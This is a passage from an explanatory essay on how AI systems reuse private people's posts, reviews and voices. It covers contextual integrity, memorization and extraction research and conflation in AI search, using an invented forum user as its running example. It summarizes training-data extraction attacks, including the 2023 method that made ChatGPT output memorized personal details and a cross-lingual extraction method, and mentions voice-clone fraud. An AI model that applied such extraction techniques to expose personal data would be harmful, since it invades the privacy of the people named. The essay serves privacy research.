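# How AI systems reuse private people's stories, words and voices in new contexts, and the harm this does

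## Private stories, their contexts and how AI systems reuse them

People who are neither public officials nor famous often share accounts of their own lives. They write forum posts and product reviews, give testimonials, record videos and, more recently, confide in chatbots. AI systems take in much of this material and later reuse it in settings those people never chose, sometimes changing what they said. A chatbot may repeat a stranger's post or include it in a summary. A speech generator can use a recording of someone's voice to read a new script in that voice.

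A personal narrative is a person's own account of their life or experience, in text, audio or video. A private individual is someone who holds no public office, is not famous, and never offered their words for general commercial or public use. Privacy disputes often concern secrets, and publicity rights developed mostly around celebrities. An unknown woman's post on an open forum involves neither, which is a large part of why the subject is hard.

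Joanne Tully, an invented example, is thirty-eight and dispatches school buses in Ohio. On a pregnancy-loss forum, under the name saltmarsh9, she wrote about losing a pregnancy at nineteen weeks. Anyone can read the forum, but only members can post. Her post names the hospital ward and ends with a joke: "At least they validated my parking. Five stars." Under her own name, she wrote in a shopping-site review that a weighted blanket got her through a bad winter and that its seam split in March. She also used her own name to post a six-minute video in which she talks about learning to swim as an adult. She has told a chatbot, with its memory feature switched on, that she is pregnant again and that her employer doesn't know.

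### Where an AI system can hold her words

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds it text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After the model has trained on a good part of the web, its parameters encode patterns of language and many facts. Some passages affect the parameters so strongly that the model can reproduce them. Researchers call this memorization, and they call it extraction when someone gets the model to output such a passage. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) brings together studies showing that models are more likely to memorize rare or unique sequences and passages that occur many times. The model does not necessarily store a memorized passage as a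 separate record, so nobody can simply find Joanne's post in the parameters and delete it.

Joanne's words could reach the training data in several ways. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, list web scraping, data brokers, licences such as Google's deal for content from the forum site Reddit, and users' own conversations with chatbots. They also report that six major American developers all use customers' chats for retraining by default, and that at least two big chatbots offer no way to opt out. What Joanne told a chatbot in private may therefore end up in the same training set as her public posts.

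With retrieval, by contrast, the system fetches documents from an outside store, often the live web, when someone asks a question, and the model uses them to answer. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) explains that with agents, which are models that choose their own searches and act on what they find, nobody knows in advance which documents will be accessed. Deletion does more good with retrieval, because once Joanne takes her post down, a new search no longer finds it unless somebody kept a copy.

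Many chatbots also have persistent memory, a store of facts from a user's past conversations that the assistant can use later. This is easily confused with memorization, and KC and colleagues distinguish the two. Someone can look for an entry in a memory store and remove it, which they can't do with a model's parameters. Joanne's news about her pregnancy may be in the store, in the training data for a later model, or in both.

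An AI system can copy a person's voice from a video that was never in its training data. Many voice generators work from a reference recording that the user supplies, and produce a voice clone, a synthetic voice that can speak any text. King and Saade open with an imagined case in which a fraudster clones someone's voice from an old YouTube video that the person had forgotten, and uses the clone to get past a bank's security checks.

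From these places her words can come back by several routes:

- A model that memorized the forum post can output it again, wholly or in part.
- A summary can join her details to another woman's facts, or to invented ones. This is conflation.
- Someone can give a model the saltmarsh9 posts and have it match them to the signed review and the video. This is re-identification.
- An assistant can carry what she confided about her pregnancy into a task where it does not belong, such as an email to her manager.
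- A generator can produce her voice, or a made-up speaker with her story, to recommend a product.

### Contextual integrity

The leading account of why such reuse can be wrong, even when it reveals no secret, is contextual integrity, which the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum first set out in full in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, where by the usual reasoning nobody has any privacy left to lose. She argued that privacy depends on whether information moves in line with the norms of the context it came from. This differs from secrecy, because a patient can tell a doctor everything without losing any privacy.

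On this view, social life divides into contexts such as healthcare, schooling, friendship and commerce. Each context consists of roles, typical activities and, above all, purposes, and norms about information develop around them. Some of these norms are law. Many are unwritten habits that differ between cultures and change over time, and people notice them mainly when somebody breaks one. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives everyday examples. People feel angry when a good friend passes on details of their troubled marriage, and they do not ask colleagues what they earn, but clients expect a lawyer to tell them where he trained.

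The early version of the theory had two sorts of norm, which Zimmer (2005) sets out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*. Norms of appropriateness govern what it is fitting to reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution govern where that information may go next. It is appropriate for a patient to tell her doctor about her body, for example, but she has no reason to mention her salary. Joanne's forum has both sorts of norm. Members describe things there that they would never bring up at work, and they do not repeat one another's stories elsewhere.

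Later versions combine these ideas into five parameters. A complete description of an information flow gives the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the information type, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. Transmission principles include "in confidence", "with consent", "for sale", "required by law" and "reciprocally", and the list is open-ended. A description that omits any of the five parameters is ambiguous. Nissenbaum cites two large survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people were sensitive to all five and interpreted incomplete descriptions in different ways.

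The amount of information shared is a poor guide to whether sharing it was wrong. Duddu's *Subtleties in Applying Contextual Integrity to Language Models* gives two examples. A hospital acts wrongly if it gives a drug company a patient's name and diagnosis, even if it shares nothing else, while a nurse can properly give a physician the patient's whole record.

Suppose a man comparing hospitals asks a chatbot what patients think of the one in Joanne's town, and the answer includes four sentences from her post, with the week of the loss and the name of the ward.

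| Parameter | On the forum | In the chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Joanne, as a bereaved member | The company that runs the chatbot |
| Recipient | Other members, and silent readers who mostly came for the same reason | A man choosing a hospital, and whoever asks something similar |
| Subject | Joanne, known as saltmarsh9 | Joanne, as an unnamed patient |
| Information type | An account of grief | Consumer feedback on a hospital |
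| Transmission principle | Reciprocal: members tell their own stories and answer each other's, and an author can edit or delete | On demand and one way, with no notice to Joanne and nothing she can withdraw |

Only the subject is still the same person, and even her role has changed. The words are identical, but the information type has changed from a story told to people who had been through the same thing to a rating.

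A mismatch like this is a breach on its face, but Nissenbaum's theory allows some new flows of information because many are useful. Her evaluation weighs the interests of the people affected, then ethical and political values such as autonomy and fairness, and then the purposes of the context itself. The man comparing hospitals gains a little from Joanne's four sentences. A woman grieving a loss of her own might gain much more, since she could take comfort from an answer that draws on what hundreds of members went through, and that would serve the forum's purpose. Verbatim sentences that mention a ward and a week serve it badly. Members who expect their words to appear in strangers' chats will write less, change the details or leave, much as patients who distrust a clinic lie to their doctors or stay away. The pooled answer may well pass Nissenbaum's evaluation, but the quoted one fails because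 it discourages the sharing that the forum depends on.

In this method, Nissenbaum gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt because she thinks they usually reflect a settled compromise. She grants that critics may call this naive, since some norms reflect what suits powerful people rather than a compromise.

### Text that was already public

Joanne put her post on an open page, and a defender of scraping can fairly say that she took a risk. Companies make the same argument more generally. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) traces it to OpenAI and the facial recognition firm Clearview AI, which have both defended their data collection by describing the data as publicly available. Under the theory of contextual integrity, this defence is flawed because it relies on a single parameter, classifying the information as public without considering who receives it and on what terms.

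Nissenbaum uses ordinary cases to show how much that omission hides. A street camera changes the transmission principle from reciprocal to one-way, because a pedestrian can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever is behind the lens. This is true even though, as the camera's defenders point out, any passer-by could see the same people. A company that records the contents of a shopper's trolley every time learns more than ten other shoppers who each glance into it on a different day. Court files put online contain the same facts as the paper files in the courthouse but reach quite different people.

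King and Saade recount how researchers at the University of Washington released MegaFace, a database of more than four million facial images for training facial recognition systems, built partly from old pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. In 2019 reporters at *The New York Times* traced pictures of small children in the database back to the people who had uploaded them. Many were the children's parents, who had chosen a public setting for a photo album. None of the uploaders knew about the database. Some of the children, by then teenagers or older, were unhappy that strangers were using their faces without their consent.

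Openness still matters, because it is evidence, and sometimes good evidence, of what the norm is. Joanne wrote her blanket review for strangers who might buy the blanket, on a page that exists to inform them. A chatbot that retrieves the review and reports it accurately to a shopper keeps every parameter close to where she set it, so she would have a weak complaint. The chatbot does something quite different when it uses the same technique to retrieve saltmarsh9.

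Such distinctions are difficult to build into a general-purpose chatbot. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) observe in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that developers used to make each system for one application, so the context stayed fixed and they could choose safeguards to suit it. Now one model corrects grammar, advises on illness and compares hospitals. Ganesh and colleagues examined eleven tools meant to protect the privacy of what people type into chatbots and found that all were designed for general use, none for a particular setting such as medicine. They focus on users' prompts, but the same difficulty applies to Joanne's post, because a safeguard cannot apply a context's norms without identifying the context.

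Sometimes there is also no norm to apply. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* concedes that norms do not cover every possible flow of information, so there may be no determinate answer to whether a given flow is appropriate. In 2015, for example, few people had a settled view on whether it was acceptable for a machine to learn to write condolences from a bereavement forum. AI agents add to the problem because one instruction can set off actions across several services. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), scholars still dispute whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory of contextual integrity. Even so, it has met less opposition than most theories. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a legal scholar's critique, mentions a review of how scientists discuss the theory, which found that their understanding of it was uneven but that none of them dissented from it.

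### An early standard for language models

In June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, Brown, Lee and colleagues applied the theory to language models in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* They argued that a model should be called privacy-preserving only if a person's data can never appear, or be inferred, outside the context in which that person expected it to appear.

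They then explained that this is hard to achieve because somebody would have to know in which contexts a piece of private information may circulate, which stretches of text contain it, and who belongs to the group that already knows it. In their example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children, and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. If all of Alice's messages were removed from the data, Bob's question would still reveal her divorce. Removing their whole conversation would still leave the one between Bob and Charlie, in which Alice never took part. Joanne's forum thread raises the same problem, because other members quoted her and one replied that she too had been on that ward at nineteen weeks. The researchers also argued that a large audience does not make a story less private, and gave a support-group forum as one example.

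Brown and colleagues cited the case of a software developer who had posted a name, address and phone number as contact details on the code-sharing site GitHub. Researchers later extracted them from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The details were public, but within a well-defined context, and Brown and colleagues wrote that "publicly accessible does not mean public-intended". They also noted that people edit and delete what they post, so a model trained on an earlier version becomes an archive they did not agree to. They argued that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use, partly because individuals can hardly give informed consent to anything else.

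This early statement deals almost entirely with training data. Mireshghallah, who co-wrote it in 2022, tried to correct that emphasis with Li in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025). They reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92 per cent dealt with memorized training data or with protecting chats from direct leaks. Fewer than 8 per cent addressed other dangers, such as agents that pass on what they have read, models that infer personal traits from innocuous text, and search tools that gather scattered facts about one person. In one test, ChatGPT's deep research feature found the name of somebody's cat, the sort of detail people use to recover passwords. Mireshghallah and Li call word-for-word leakage from the main training run overrated, but they take the risk seriously for later stages of training, which use smaller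 datasets and repeat them more often.

The 2022 argument holds up better as a definition than as an account of the dangers. Part of it is out of date, because Brown and colleagues supported their claim that models do not understand context with studies of chatbots that are now long obsolete. Another part applies however capable the model is, because a text often doesn't include its own context. A scraped copy of Joanne's post may lack the forum's pinned rules and the replies beneath it, and even a careful human editor who had only the post's four sentences could not reliably tell whom she wrote them for.

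Taken literally, the word "never" also makes the standard stricter than the theory behind it. Historians and reporters move words out of their expected setting every day, often to good effect, and under Nissenbaum's evaluation such moves can be acceptable. The standard omits that evaluation, which fits Duddu's complaint that research on language models tends to skip the evaluative step.

### When the words themselves are wrong

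Contextual integrity deals with where information goes, so it offers much less when false information reaches the right place. Joanne T. wrote in her review that the weighted blanket's seam split. Suppose the shopping site puts an automatic summary above the reviews, stating that she found the blanket durable. The recipients are the shoppers she wrote for, the subject and topic are unchanged, and she accepted long ago that the site would display her opinion. Every parameter is in order, although the summary misrepresents her review.

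The joke about the parking is a subtler case. Members of the forum correctly read it as the bitter remark of someone who had just had the worst day of her life. A system that summarizes patients' opinions may list free parking among the hospital's strengths and cite her five-star comment as evidence, quoting her exactly but reversing her meaning. *Context Collapse* (2026), which examines why generative AI meets resistance in workplaces, argues that data loses value when a system stores it away from the relationships that gave it meaning. The same explanation applies here. The joke is misrepresented because it was taken out of context, whereas the blanket summary was wrong even though nothing was taken out of context.

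So we need a second test for misrepresentation, which is output that attributes to a person words, acts, views or endorsements that are not theirs, or that changes the sense of what they said. Contextual integrity can handle distortions tolerably well, because it has no fixed list of transmission principles. One could add "unaltered" and treat a distorted quotation as a breach. But it can't handle inventions. If a chatbot makes up a sentence and attributes it to Joanne, no information has passed from her to anyone, so there is no flow to assess.

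Legal scholars made a similar division well before chatbots. *Data Protection, Privacy and Identity* (2011) argues for keeping the three rights in its title separate in European law, and one of the two distinctions it uses is "alethic/nonalethic", from the Greek word for truth. Richardson (2018), in *A Virtual ‘Puppet’*, starts from *Garcia v. Google*, a case in which a film-maker dubbed an actor's performance with words she never spoke. Richardson thinks the language of privacy does not describe what such a person loses, and that lawmakers should frame the law around identity directly if the aim is to let individuals keep control over how their identity takes shape.

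### Four kinds of harm

Together, the two tests distinguish four things that can happen to Joanne. These often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

Exposure happens when people learn something true about Joanne that she did not mean them to learn. Her manager finds out that she is pregnant, or a neighbour works out who saltmarsh9 is. A hint or a correct inference is enough, even without a verbatim leak. Exposure may also happen without any unlawful act. KC and colleagues use the term "compositional harm" for cases where each step is lawful and necessary for the harm, and the steps together carry information somewhere that breaks the norms of the setting it came from. In their everyday example, someone confides in a friend, the friend lets it slip at a dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. In Joanne's case, a forum operator might permit crawling, a group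 might compile a dataset, a developer might train on it, and a user might ask an idle question. An auditor who checked these four parties separately could approve each one.

An AI system can falsely attribute a view to someone without disclosing a private fact. The summary that calls her blanket durable reveals nothing about her, but it presents her as vouching for something she criticized. American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, treats disclosure and false attribution differently. *PRIVACY 6.1*, from the teaching site Revolutions in Communication, explains that a person may sue over the publication of private facts, even true ones, and separately over "false light", which resembles libel and usually requires that the publisher knew of the falsehood or recklessly disregarded it. That requirement looks hard to apply to a sentence no human wrote.

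People can lose control over their accounts even when the output is accurate and nobody can tell whom it concerns. Joanne might delete her post after a year because she no longer wants that day described in those words, but a model that memorized the post can still reproduce it. She can't add what has happened since, or decide that the story is now only for her sister. This is the vaguest of the four harms, since every quotation takes some control away from the speaker and most people tolerate that. How serious it is seems to depend on how intimate the account is and whether it can still be corrected or withdrawn.

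Commercial use is a different kind of wrong, because the output may be true, harmless and even flattering. The person can still object that somebody is using her voice or story to sell something without asking her. Lawyers call this misappropriation of name or likeness. For celebrities the claim is called the right of publicity, and for private people it is sometimes called "commercialization", according to Revolutions in Communication's *PRIVACY AND MEDIA LAW*. The five parameters handle this badly because they cover the flow of information to a recipient but not what the recipient then does with it. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter. By 2019 she was coming round to the idea, with company takeovers in mind. A buyer can acquire a firm's data by purchasing the firm, even where the two firms could not lawfully have shared that data.

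An advertisement could do all four at once by using Joanne's cloned voice to tell the story from the forum and then recommend a fertility supplement she has never taken. A published correction would address the false recommendation, but it would also tell readers that the story of the lost pregnancy was hers.

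## Posts that a trained model can repeat

Most forum posts in a model's training data probably never appear word for word in its output, and researchers still disagree about how to tell when one does.

### How training stores a passage

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole:

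Pr(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token and the bar means "given". Training changes the parameters to increase this product for the text in the training set.

In Joanne's joke, "parking" follows the words "At least they validated my". On a page about losing a pregnancy, a model that has learned general English might instead give "feelings" a high probability there. Training therefore shifts the parameters slightly to make "parking" more likely after those words, and does the same for every other token of the post. Later training on billions of other passages may undo these shifts. If enough of the change survives at each token, a model given the opening words will produce the rest, because each token it outputs joins the context that makes the next one likely.

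*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model would score perfectly on its training task, predicting text, if it could recite its whole training set, but the set is far too large for that. A model's error on particular training passages can still be abnormally low, even though large models on average predict unseen pages almost as well as the pages they trained on. Many people took that average similarity to mean that the models memorized next to nothing.

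Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that memorization grows with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the training data and the length of the prompt. Each relationship is log-linear, so each doubling of the number of copies, for example, adds about the same amount of memorization.

Copies matter because each one shifts the model's parameters in the same way. GPT-2's training data included a web page that listed links to forum threads, some of them many times. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times. The middle-sized version reproduced about half of those, and the smallest reproduced none. This is probably because a larger model has more room for a shift to survive alongside all the others, although researchers only partly understand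 why models memorise some passages and not others. Size also had an effect in later models. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared two sizes of Meta's LLaMA. Copied runs of 50 tokens or more made up 0.29 per cent of the smaller model's output and 0.79 per cent of the larger one's.

A longer prompt helps because it narrows down the possible continuations. Thousands of texts contain "At least they", but only one contains Joanne's three preceding sentences. In one of Carlini and Tramèr's tests, GPT-2 correctly continued pi to 25 places when given only the opening digits, and to 799 when the prompt also named pi.

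### Defining and measuring memorization

A model has to memorize some things, such as spelling, to be useful. To pick out the worrying cases, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues defined k-eidetic memorization, named after eidetic, or photographic, memory. A string is k-eidetic memorized if it appears in at most k training documents and some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. Memorization is more worrying when k is low. A standard software licence appears in thousands of documents, and nobody minds if a model recites it. Joanne's post would be 1-eidetic as long as it stayed on one page, even if five members quoted it in the replies, because the definition counts documents rather than occurrences.

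Nasr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memorization by who could find the prompt that makes a model repeat a passage. Researchers test for discoverable memorization by giving the model the exact text that preceded the passage in training, while extractable memorization is what someone without access to the training data could bring out. They report that many models can complete roughly 1 per cent of their training data when given about 50 tokens of the preceding text.

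The usual minimum for a match is also 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Nasr and colleagues chose it after checking news articles written after the training sets were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe. The minimum is a standard of proof and a poor measure of harm. Joanne's whole joke, "At least they validated my parking. Five stars", is eight words long. If a model output it exactly, researchers using this minimum would not count it as a match, but several members of the forum would immediately recognize it as hers.

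Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a passage once and then not again. Probabilistic extraction, which Hayes and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes account of this. If a passage has probability q of appearing in one attempt, the chance that it fails to appear in n independent attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

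1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this chance is at least p. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) solve the formula for the number of attempts needed, which is log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

Suppose a passage has 50 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9. Then q is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. It takes about 135 attempts to have an even chance of seeing the passage, and about 890 to be 99 per cent sure of it. Small changes in the probability of each token make an enormous difference:

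| Probability of each of 50 tokens | Probability q of the whole passage | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 135 |
| 0.8 | 0.000014 | about 49,000 |

In real passages the probabilities vary, and a single improbable word can sharply reduce q. The system's settings also affect whether it repeats a passage. A system that always outputs the most likely token would produce all four of these passages at the first attempt, because each token in them has a probability above 0.5 and no other token could be more likely.

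### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

The two best-known extraction studies dealt with models that are now obsolete. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and inspected 1,800 that looked likely to contain memorized text. OpenAI checked the samples against the training data, and 604 did contain memorized text. Much of it was dull text such as headlines, error logs and licences. But 46 of the samples named people who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details. Of those 32, 16 gave the details of private individuals, or about one in every 38 memorized samples, and the rest gave those of businesses. One extracted passage included the usernames of six people in a chat-room conversation that appeared in a single training document. Some of the memorized text had since disappeared from the web pages it came from.

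ChatGPT looked much safer at first, because in normal use only about 0.02 per cent of the tokens from its gpt-3.5-turbo model belonged to long runs of text copied from the web. Nasr and colleagues then found a way to make the model stop behaving like a chatbot, which made it output training data about 150 times as often. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, and they estimated that spending more would recover over ten times as many. Of the outputs they checked for personal details, 16.9 per cent contained real details the model had memorized, such as phone numbers, e-mail addresses and birthdays, which belonged to dozens of people in all.

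The 16.9 per cent figure describes the output of a malfunctioning chatbot, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would come across a stranger's phone number. The method also failed on every other commercial model the researchers tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing it. The study's more lasting result is that ChatGPT's apparently safe output was poor evidence of what its parameters contained.

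### Recall or good prediction?

Sceptics say that models produce many supposedly extracted details from clues in the prompt, not from memory. An e-mail address often contains its owner's name, so a prompt that includes the name already contains most of the answer. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in 32 languages, using three models with public training data. Given the text that came just before, the largest model completed 1.08 per cent of e-mail addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers. On average, the prompt already contained about 90 per cent of the e-mail address when the model succeeded, compared with 50 per cent when it failed. Many of the recovered phone numbers came after a fax number that differed from them by a digit or two. When the researchers set aside prompts with large overlaps, recovery fell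 almost to zero in every language.

When they also tried giving the models only a person's name, the models returned the right e-mail address in at most 0.06 per cent of cases. About 80 per cent of these correct addresses were Gmail addresses, typically built from the name in an obvious way. The models could produce such addresses even when they were not in the training data.

Models can also complete longer passages they never saw, and some researchers conclude, as in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) agree that this happens and give their own example. One published test for memorization succeeds on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about the shots you don't take, but it succeeds equally well, on the same 2023-era model,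 with something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026.

They deny that this makes extraction worthless. Their remedy is a matched comparison: score passages from the training data and similar passages from outside it in exactly the same way, and see how far the unseen ones get. If there are N unseen passages, a candidate receives the value

(1 + the number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

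and counts as memorized only if this value is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen beforehand. The test disposes of cues in the prompt as well, provided the unseen passages come with similar cues. Whatever helps the model to complete the one kind of text helps it with the other, and the bar rises.

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2, a model with public training data, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries it had trained on and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Given the preceding 50 tokens, the model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54 per cent of the training passages. It did the same for 1.84 per cent of the unseen passages, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was no better than ordinary prediction. For 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74 per cent and 0.04 per cent, and those few unseen matches turned out to be text that was in the training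 data. When the researchers scored passages by their probability under the model, instead of by whether its single most likely output matched, they could classify 2.64 per cent of the 50-token endings as memorized, with a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent.

So the sceptics are largely right about short strings, including most of the contact details that earlier studies counted, but wrong about long passages. Even for short strings, their method may exclude too much, because an address can be both memorized and easy to predict, and a test that drops every prompt with a strong cue will miss such cases. Whether the model memorized an address or guessed it also matters less to the woman whose address it reveals, since a correct guess exposes her just as much.

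It is also common to exaggerate how much models memorize. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), by the lead researcher of the Wikipedia study, criticizes a widely discussed paper which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 or 90 per cent of a book. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset.) That figure counted matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 outputs per excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. In 24 of the 243 results, the paper claimed coverage of between 20 and 51 per cent although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. Cooper accepts the paper's separate finding of matches hundreds of words long, but went public with the criticism because people considering copyright suits had been asking about the work. To show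 that a model had memorized her post, Joanne would have to meet the same standard of proof with only a few sentences of text, while a novelist has a whole book.

### Recent tests on books, e-mail and translations

Cooper and colleagues also tested whole books on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, comparing each with a later book by the same author that the model had not trained on. By this measure the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but within 100,000 attempts one could expect only 12.3 per cent of the book to appear word for word. Some of the memorized passages had probabilities around 10⁻²¹, and at a thousand attempts a second it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to be reasonably sure of producing one. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage extractably memorized only if it passes such a comparison and appears within a realistic number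 of attempts. The model had memorized practically none of *Killer Instinct*, which was also in its training data, so training on a book does not guarantee that a model will memorize it.

Later training on a small dataset is riskier, as Mireshghallah and Li warned. Luo, Yu and colleagues further trained a model of 1.1 billion parameters on the e-mails of the collapsed energy company Enron. Afterwards, 213 of 3,000 e-mail addresses and 5 of 3,000 phone numbers had at least an even chance of appearing within 10,000 attempts. The researchers removed other addresses from the prompts, but people's names could remain, so the model may have predicted some of the 213 from names instead of recalling them. A diffusion language model, which fills in blanks across a whole passage instead of writing from left to right, produced only 16 addresses and no phone numbers after the same training. The researchers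 suggest that hiding words at random during its training disrupts the learning of long unbroken sequences. However, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters and far more training leaked about as much as the small left-to-right model.

Models can also repeat personal details from English training text when prompted in another language. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, took English web passages that led up to a Twitter handle, e-mail address or phone number and translated them into French, German, Italian and Spanish. Compared with the English originals, the translations got models to produce up to 91.4 per cent as many handles, 69.2 per cent as many e-mail addresses and 28.6 per cent as many phone numbers. The figures were highest for multilingual models and much lower for models trained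 mainly on English. The researchers searched the web for a sample of the translations and found no copies, so the translations were probably not in the training data.

Nazare and colleagues did not control for cues, however, and names pass through translation unchanged. Handles were recovered most often and phone numbers least often, as one would expect if some were predicted from a name. The recovered phone numbers are harder to explain that way, unless a similar number appeared nearby. Rewording the passages reduced recovery more than translating them did. An English paraphrase yielded only a quarter to a third as many handles and e-mail addresses as the original wording, and a paraphrase in another language yielded about a tenth as many.

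### One post and a much-copied story

The chance that a model will repeat any one person's forum post word for word in ordinary use looks very small, though this is a rough estimate because none of these studies measured it. OLMo 2 completed fewer than one in a hundred Wikipedia passages, even when given the exact words that came before. Other sites constantly copy Wikipedia, so the rate is probably lower for a post that exists on only one page. The man comparing hospitals would also ask in his own words rather than type 50 tokens of Joanne's post, and paraphrasing makes a model much less likely to reproduce the text.

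One result in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) seems to contradict this. The paper tested 1,000 passages that each occurred only once in the training data, and its best method recovered the second half of about 51 per cent of them from the first half. But the passages came from a benchmark made for extraction contests, and a success rate so far above the usual 1 per cent suggests that they were unusually easy to extract. "Once" also counts only exact copies, so the data may contain near-copies of a passage, such as a version with different punctuation.

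A model may repeat a post that appeared only once in its training data, and forum habits raise the risk by duplicating text. Members quote one another, so a moving post may appear ten times in its own thread. One of the random strings that Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 had occurred just ten times, all in the same document. Many forums also let members add a signature that appears under everything they write, and on pregnancy-loss forums people often use it to list their losses and the dates. None of these studies tested signatures, but a member with several hundred posts may well be at greater risk from her signature than from any story she has told.

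The risk is higher for a story that spreads. If somebody posts a screenshot of the parking joke with the two paragraphs before it, a humour site types it out and forty other sites copy that, each copy that reaches the training data makes a model more likely to repeat the same words. Developers remove many duplicate pages before training, but trimmed or lightly edited copies can slip through. We can't infer how many repetitions a current model needs from the 33 that were enough for GPT-2, because today's models are far larger and their data is cleaner. The better Joanne told the story, the more people will have copied it, and by then deleting the original achieves little.

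If a model could repeat only one in every ten thousand posts, a forum with 200,000 posts would still contain twenty such posts, and the people who wrote them would have no way of knowing that theirs were among them.

### What a model can answer without reciting

A model may be unable to reproduce a single line of Joanne's post and still give its contents when somebody asks the right question. Reciting the post requires one exact sequence of tokens, each probable after the last, while answering requires only an association, such as one between a hospital's name and complaints about one of its wards. Many differently worded posts can build that association together. A model may also be able to recite a post but not answer questions about it. Models that write from left to right have shown what researchers call the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B often fails to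 supply that B is A. Such a model might continue Joanne's post perfectly from its opening sentence but fail to identify her when somebody asks which patients lost a pregnancy on that ward.

The largest model in the study by Luo, Chen and colleagues produced some e-mail addresses when given a name and completed others when given the original text. The two lists had only three addresses in common, a small share of those produced from a name. Nazare and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers translated passages from books into languages that the books had never been published in. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, named the book and its author for 69 per cent of the passages, although it could not have memorized the translated sentences.

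This means that no single test can show Joanne what a model has retained from her post. Even if a developer looks for copied passages and finds none of hers, the model may still connect her username with a lost pregnancy. She might instead use membership inference, which estimates from a model's probabilities whether a particular text was in the training data. But Al Sahili and colleagues cite work showing that how easily a text can be detected this way does not indicate how easily it can be extracted. Filters that compare a model's output with known text could stop it from reciting her post, but not from telling her story in other words.

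## Answers that mix a person's real details with false ones

A system that rewords Joanne's story can give a false account of her even when every detail comes from a real page. AI search engines and many chatbots answer questions about people by writing a new text from the pages they find. When a model has no pages to work from, it can make up an answer, and some of the details may still be true.

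### How several pages become one account

Suppose a parent types "Joanne Tully school bus Ohio" into an AI search engine. The system runs one or more web searches and fetches the matching pages. Whole pages are often too long to use, so it cuts them into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. It then ranks the passages, typically by converting the question and each passage into a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists are. The system puts the highest-ranked passages into the model's prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

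A high rank means a passage is on the right topic, but the passage may still be false, a joke or about the wrong woman. Suppose a local paper reported that a dispatcher called Denise Howell had left a child on a parked bus, and added three paragraphs later, "She served a two-month suspension in 2019." If the system cuts the article between those paragraphs, the later passage has a "she" but no name. In the prompt, it may come right after the caption of Joanne's swimming video, which gives her name and job. A model can easily join the two into a sentence about Joanne Tully, an Ohio dispatcher who served a suspension in 2019. A reader who clicks the links will find real pages that mention the job and the suspension.

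An AI system can conflate two people who share a name even when it excerpts its sources properly. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* mentions that Perplexity, an AI search engine, has mixed up the biographies of namesakes.

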